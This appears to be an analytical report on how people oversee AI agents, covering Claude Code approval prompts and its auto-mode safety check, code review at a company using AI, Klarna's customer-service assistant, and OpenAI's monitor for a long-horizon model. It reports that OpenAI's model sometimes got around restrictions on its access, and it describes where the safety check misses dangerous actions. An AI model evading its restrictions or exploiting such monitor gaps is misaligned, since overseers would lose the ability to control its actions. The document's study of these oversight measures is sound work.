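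### How often users say yes

Until August 2026, Claude Code's standard settings required users to approve file changes and commands. Users approved 97 per cent of these prompts but rejected 39 per cent of the agent's plans for whole tasks, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). People evidently do object to the direction of the work when asked about it, although many may have rejected a plan because they preferred another approach, not because it was dangerous.

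Many users had also arranged to see fewer prompts. In June 2026, about half of Claude Code's command-line users had written a rule that let some commands run without approval. Many of these rules covered programs that can run almost any code, so they removed far more protection than users may have realised. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off altogether.

In Anthropic's February figures, people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns (stretches of work between the agent starting and stopping), against 5 per cent for newcomers.

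Anthropic interpreted this as experienced users switching from approving each step to watching for trouble. It acknowledged other explanations. Experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more correction, and newcomers approve actions partly because the default settings require it. People who reach 750 sessions may also have trusted the agent more from the start.

### Attention or habit

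An approval rate does not show whether a user is careful. Suppose that ten of every 1,000 prompts are dangerous and that two users each approve 97 per cent of prompts. The careful user refuses all ten dangerous prompts and 20 that are merely unhelpful. The careless user refuses 30 at random, which stops an average of 0.3 dangerous prompts per 1,000.

Anthropic's experiment measured the more useful figure, the share of dangerous actions that people refuse. A research firm recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 per cent) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts, a steeper decline than Mackworth found among people watching a dial.

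This is strong evidence that a long series of prompts encourages people to click without reading, but weaker evidence about how an engineer would guard a company's live database. The testers knew someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful, but they had nothing of their own to lose in the test environment. Those who got through 50 prompts may also have been hastier to begin with.

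The experiment does not settle whether experienced users who skip the prompts supervise well by other means. Their interruptions are an imperfect guide, because a user who stops a slow agent may not have been looking for danger. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32 per cent of cases), but in 17 per cent the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

Anthropic could test whether experienced users are paying attention or approving out of habit by giving them and newcomers the same planted commands. If experienced users saw fewer prompts but refused a larger share of the dangerous ones, they would be using their attention better. Reading times would also help, because someone who spends two seconds on a harmless file search and 20 on a database deletion is probably reading both, while someone who spends two seconds on each probably isn't. For sessions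 without approvals, the main measure would be the share of harmful actions that users interrupted in time. Anthropic would also need to follow the same people as they gained experience, so that it did not mistake a change in who uses the product for a change in behaviour.

A deletion may take less than a second, too little time for even an attentive user to interrupt it. Interruption works only when the harm takes several steps to develop. Half of Claude Code's turns last under about 45 seconds, which a person can easily follow. But by January 2026 the longest 0.1% of turns ran for more than 45 minutes, and few people will watch a screen for that long when they have other work to do.

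### Letting software choose the cases

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic began making auto mode, which replaces most approval prompts with an automated check, the default on several of its plans. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the agent can search files and edit those inside the project without a check. For most other actions, including commands and changes elsewhere on the computer, a second AI model decides whether the user has authorised the action and whether it could do serious damage. This model receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations cannot influence its decision.

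When the check blocks an action, the agent normally looks for a safer method. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, it stops and a person decides. If nobody is available because the agent is running in the background, the program ends, which is the nearest software equivalent of an autonomous vehicle's minimal risk condition.

In the experiment with planted commands, the check blocked 937 of the 1,053. The testers refused only six of the 116 it missed. Requiring both the check and a tester to approve each command would have raised the share caught from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent. If the two had failed independently, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116.

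The check did less well on real mistakes. For an earlier version, Anthropic collected 52 cases in which an agent tried to do more than its user wanted. The check missed 17 per cent of them, or about nine. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be between 9 and 30 per cent. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user said as permission. Anthropic warned that auto mode was no substitute for careful human review of critical systems.

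Anthropic later hired Apollo Research, a British AI safety firm, to attack the check with artificial examples. After Anthropic strengthened the check, its miss rate on these examples fell from 12 to 7 per cent. Apollo had kept some of the examples secret, so the improvement did not come only from fitting the check to known ones.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in these results. It reported that business customers who adopted auto mode completed about 25 per cent more code changes, though these customers may already have been more productive. It also found serious unintended harm in 2.4 per cent of auto mode sessions and 6.3 per cent of manually approved ones, but it looked only at sessions that its safety systems had already flagged, and users had chosen the mode themselves. The results from the planted commands are better evidence, because people and software faced the same commands.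 They support replacing prompts that people approve by reflex, but not removing a specialist who reads a small number of risky requests.

### Reviewing twice as much code

Programmers also oversee agents by reviewing finished work. An author submits a pull request, a proposal to change a shared project. A colleague usually reads it and may ask for corrections before someone merges it.

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per person within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Because developers started using AI tools at different times, the study could compare the change in each person's output after they started with the change over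 the same months among colleagues whose use of AI had not changed. This removes the effect of events that touched everyone, such as a holiday or a reorganisation, but not the effect of other changes that a developer made in the same month as adopting AI.

The company met its target in the tenth month. The researchers' main estimate links AI use to a rise of about 46 per cent in each developer's output, and company-wide trends account for the rest of the doubling. They are more confident of the effect's direction than its size, because some of their other methods gave much smaller effects.

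| Measure | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer each month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a comment written by a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |
| Share merged | 91% | 85% |

The number of pull requests at the company rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share of pull requests with no human review rose from 11 to 32 per cent. For every 100 pull requests before the change, the number without human review rose from 11 to about 99. The number with a written human comment also rose, from 39 to about 65, so people were doing more reviewing in total.

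As with a growing robotaxi fleet, the ratio changed because the work grew faster than the staff, without the company needing to dismiss any reviewers. Before the volume grew, the slowest tenth of pull requests that received written human comments took at least 63 hours to complete. That threshold rose to 114 hours at its peak and was still about 73 in 2026. The company reduced its overall delays mainly by sending fewer changes to people, much as Waymo responded to the San Francisco blackout by having its vehicles send fewer requests.

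He and colleagues describe the merge rate as essentially flat, which is a little generous because the share that was never merged rose from 9 to 15 per cent. The merge rate is also a poor measure of quality if reviewers have become more lenient. Outcomes after merging are more informative. Reverts, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly as a share of all pull requests. Developers who had merged AI-written code were also no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature afterwards, once the researchers allowed for how busy those developers were.

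These results are evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but they leave out faults that customers encountered, service failures, and how hard the code will be to maintain. A mistake that nobody notices for a year produces no revert until then. The researchers also could not tell whether a later fix touched the same files as the original change. The company could learn what the missing reviews would have caught by having reviewers examine a random sample of the changes that went in without those reviews.

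The target measured merged pull requests but not the quality of review, so a manager following it would have seen only success. But output barely changed when the company announced the target, and rose instead as individual developers adopted the tools and used them more. The study therefore shows how a commercial target can hide a loss of oversight, but it does not establish that the target caused the loss.

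### What Klarna told investors

Klarna, the Swedish buy-now-pay-later company, made its shrinking workforce part of its case to investors. In February 2024, it announced that a customer-service assistant built with OpenAI was doing the work of 700 full-time employees. Fortune (2024) reported that the assistant was handling two-thirds of customer chats and that Klarna expected a $40 million benefit. According to company figures in CX Network's *Klarna closer to IPO as AI and automation boost pays off*, the assistant had 2.3 million conversations in its first month, repeat inquiries fell by 25 per cent, and problems were resolved in under two minutes instead of 11.

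The figure of 700 is the assistant's workload expressed as a number of workers, not a count of people who left, and it depends on how much work Klarna assumed each person could do. It implies about 3,300 conversations per worker in a month. At 160 working hours, that leaves less than three minutes for each, although customers had previously needed 11 minutes. The figure could still be right, because workers can handle several chats at once. In August 2024, Fortune noted that Klarna outsourced its customer service, so many of the workers the assistant replaced would not have appeared in Klarna's own headcount.

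That headcount did fall, from 5,527 full-time employees at the end of 2022 to 4,352 a year later and 3,422 at the end of 2024, according to Klarna's filing for a stock-market listing, quoted by the trade publication Banking Dive. Klarna attributed the reduction to a decision to cut staff and to its use of AI, and told investors to expect further cuts. But more than half of the fall, 1,175 of 2,105 jobs, came by the end of 2023, before Klarna announced what the assistant could do. The assistant's success in early 2024 cannot explain those losses, though other uses of AI may have contributed.

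Klarna's shares began trading on 10 September 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Klarna IPO Lowballed Burrito Loan Model’s Risk, Suit Says* (2025). In its results for the last quarter of that year, Klarna reported that headcount had fallen 49 per cent since 2022 and that revenue per employee had reached $1.24 million, which it presented as proof that a company could "do more with less". Revenue had also doubled, so revenue per employee would have doubled even if headcount had not changed.

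PYMNTS's *Klarna Hits First $1 Billion Revenue Quarter as Banking Users Double*, citing the Financial Times, reported that Klarna's shares fell by a quarter on the day of the results and had lost 66 per cent since the listing. Klarna had made a net loss of $273 million in 2025, after a profit of $21 million the year before. Investors were reacting to the losses too, so the fall does not show what they thought of the staff cuts. But a smaller workforce was not enough to keep the price up, which contradicts the simple version of the investor argument about Tesla's empty seats.

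The evidence that Klarna later turned back to human agents is thin. Writing on a small investment site, Miller (2026), in *Klarna's AI-Driven Customer Service Strategy Faces Challenges*, reported that problems with the assistant had led the company to combine it with human agents. Miller also credited the assistant with the work of about 800 people, so Klarna had evidently not abandoned it. People had already been handling up to a third of chats in the assistant's first month. A return to human agents would therefore be a change in how Klarna divided the work between people and the assistant. An investor judging the original claim would need to know how often the assistant passed a customer to a person, and how many customers gave up before it did.

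### OpenAI's restrictions on its own agents

In 2026, OpenAI paused access to a model it had designed to work alone for very long periods, according to its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (published 20 July 2026). During limited use by staff, the model had sometimes got around restrictions on what it could reach, a behaviour that OpenAI's earlier tests had not revealed. A simple account of commercial pressure would predict the opposite response, with companies loosening oversight as their agents improve because they want to use them heavily in their own research.

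The incidents exposed a weakness in approval prompts that attention alone would not fix. A long task may consist of thousands of steps that each look acceptable but together lead to something the user would have refused, and a person who approves them one at a time may never see their combined effect. A model that persists at a hard problem also has more chances to find a gap in its restrictions.

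OpenAI restored limited access under a monitor that follows the entire session. If the monitor detects signs that the model is evading a limit, it can pause the work and alert the user, who examines what happened and decides whether to continue. OpenAI also gave users a clearer record of the model's actions and trained the model to keep following instructions over long tasks. The user's role is now close to a remote assistant's, with the advantage that a paused session can wait until the user understands it.

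OpenAI tested the monitor by recreating a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged every action they missed to be minor. The result is encouraging but hard to compare with Anthropic's, because OpenAI gave no catch rate and the model did not necessarily repeat the same behaviour in each replay.

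The pause is good evidence that a company under strong competitive pressure may still add oversight even when doing so slows its own work. It is hard to judge how much the pause slowed OpenAI, because the company did not disclose how long it lasted or what work it delayed. The model was not yet a product, so pausing it turned away no paying customers. OpenAI's own systems were also exposed to much of the risk, whereas when a robotaxi firm cuts its remote staff, other people have to wait behind its stopped cars.

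Commercial pressure may matter more in later adjustments to the monitor. OpenAI made the first version deliberately cautious and has since adjusted it to interrupt staff less often, while aiming to keep the protection as strong. Fewer interruptions would be an improvement if the monitor still catches as many harmful sessions. OpenAI could demonstrate this by publishing the monitor's catch rate before and after each adjustment.
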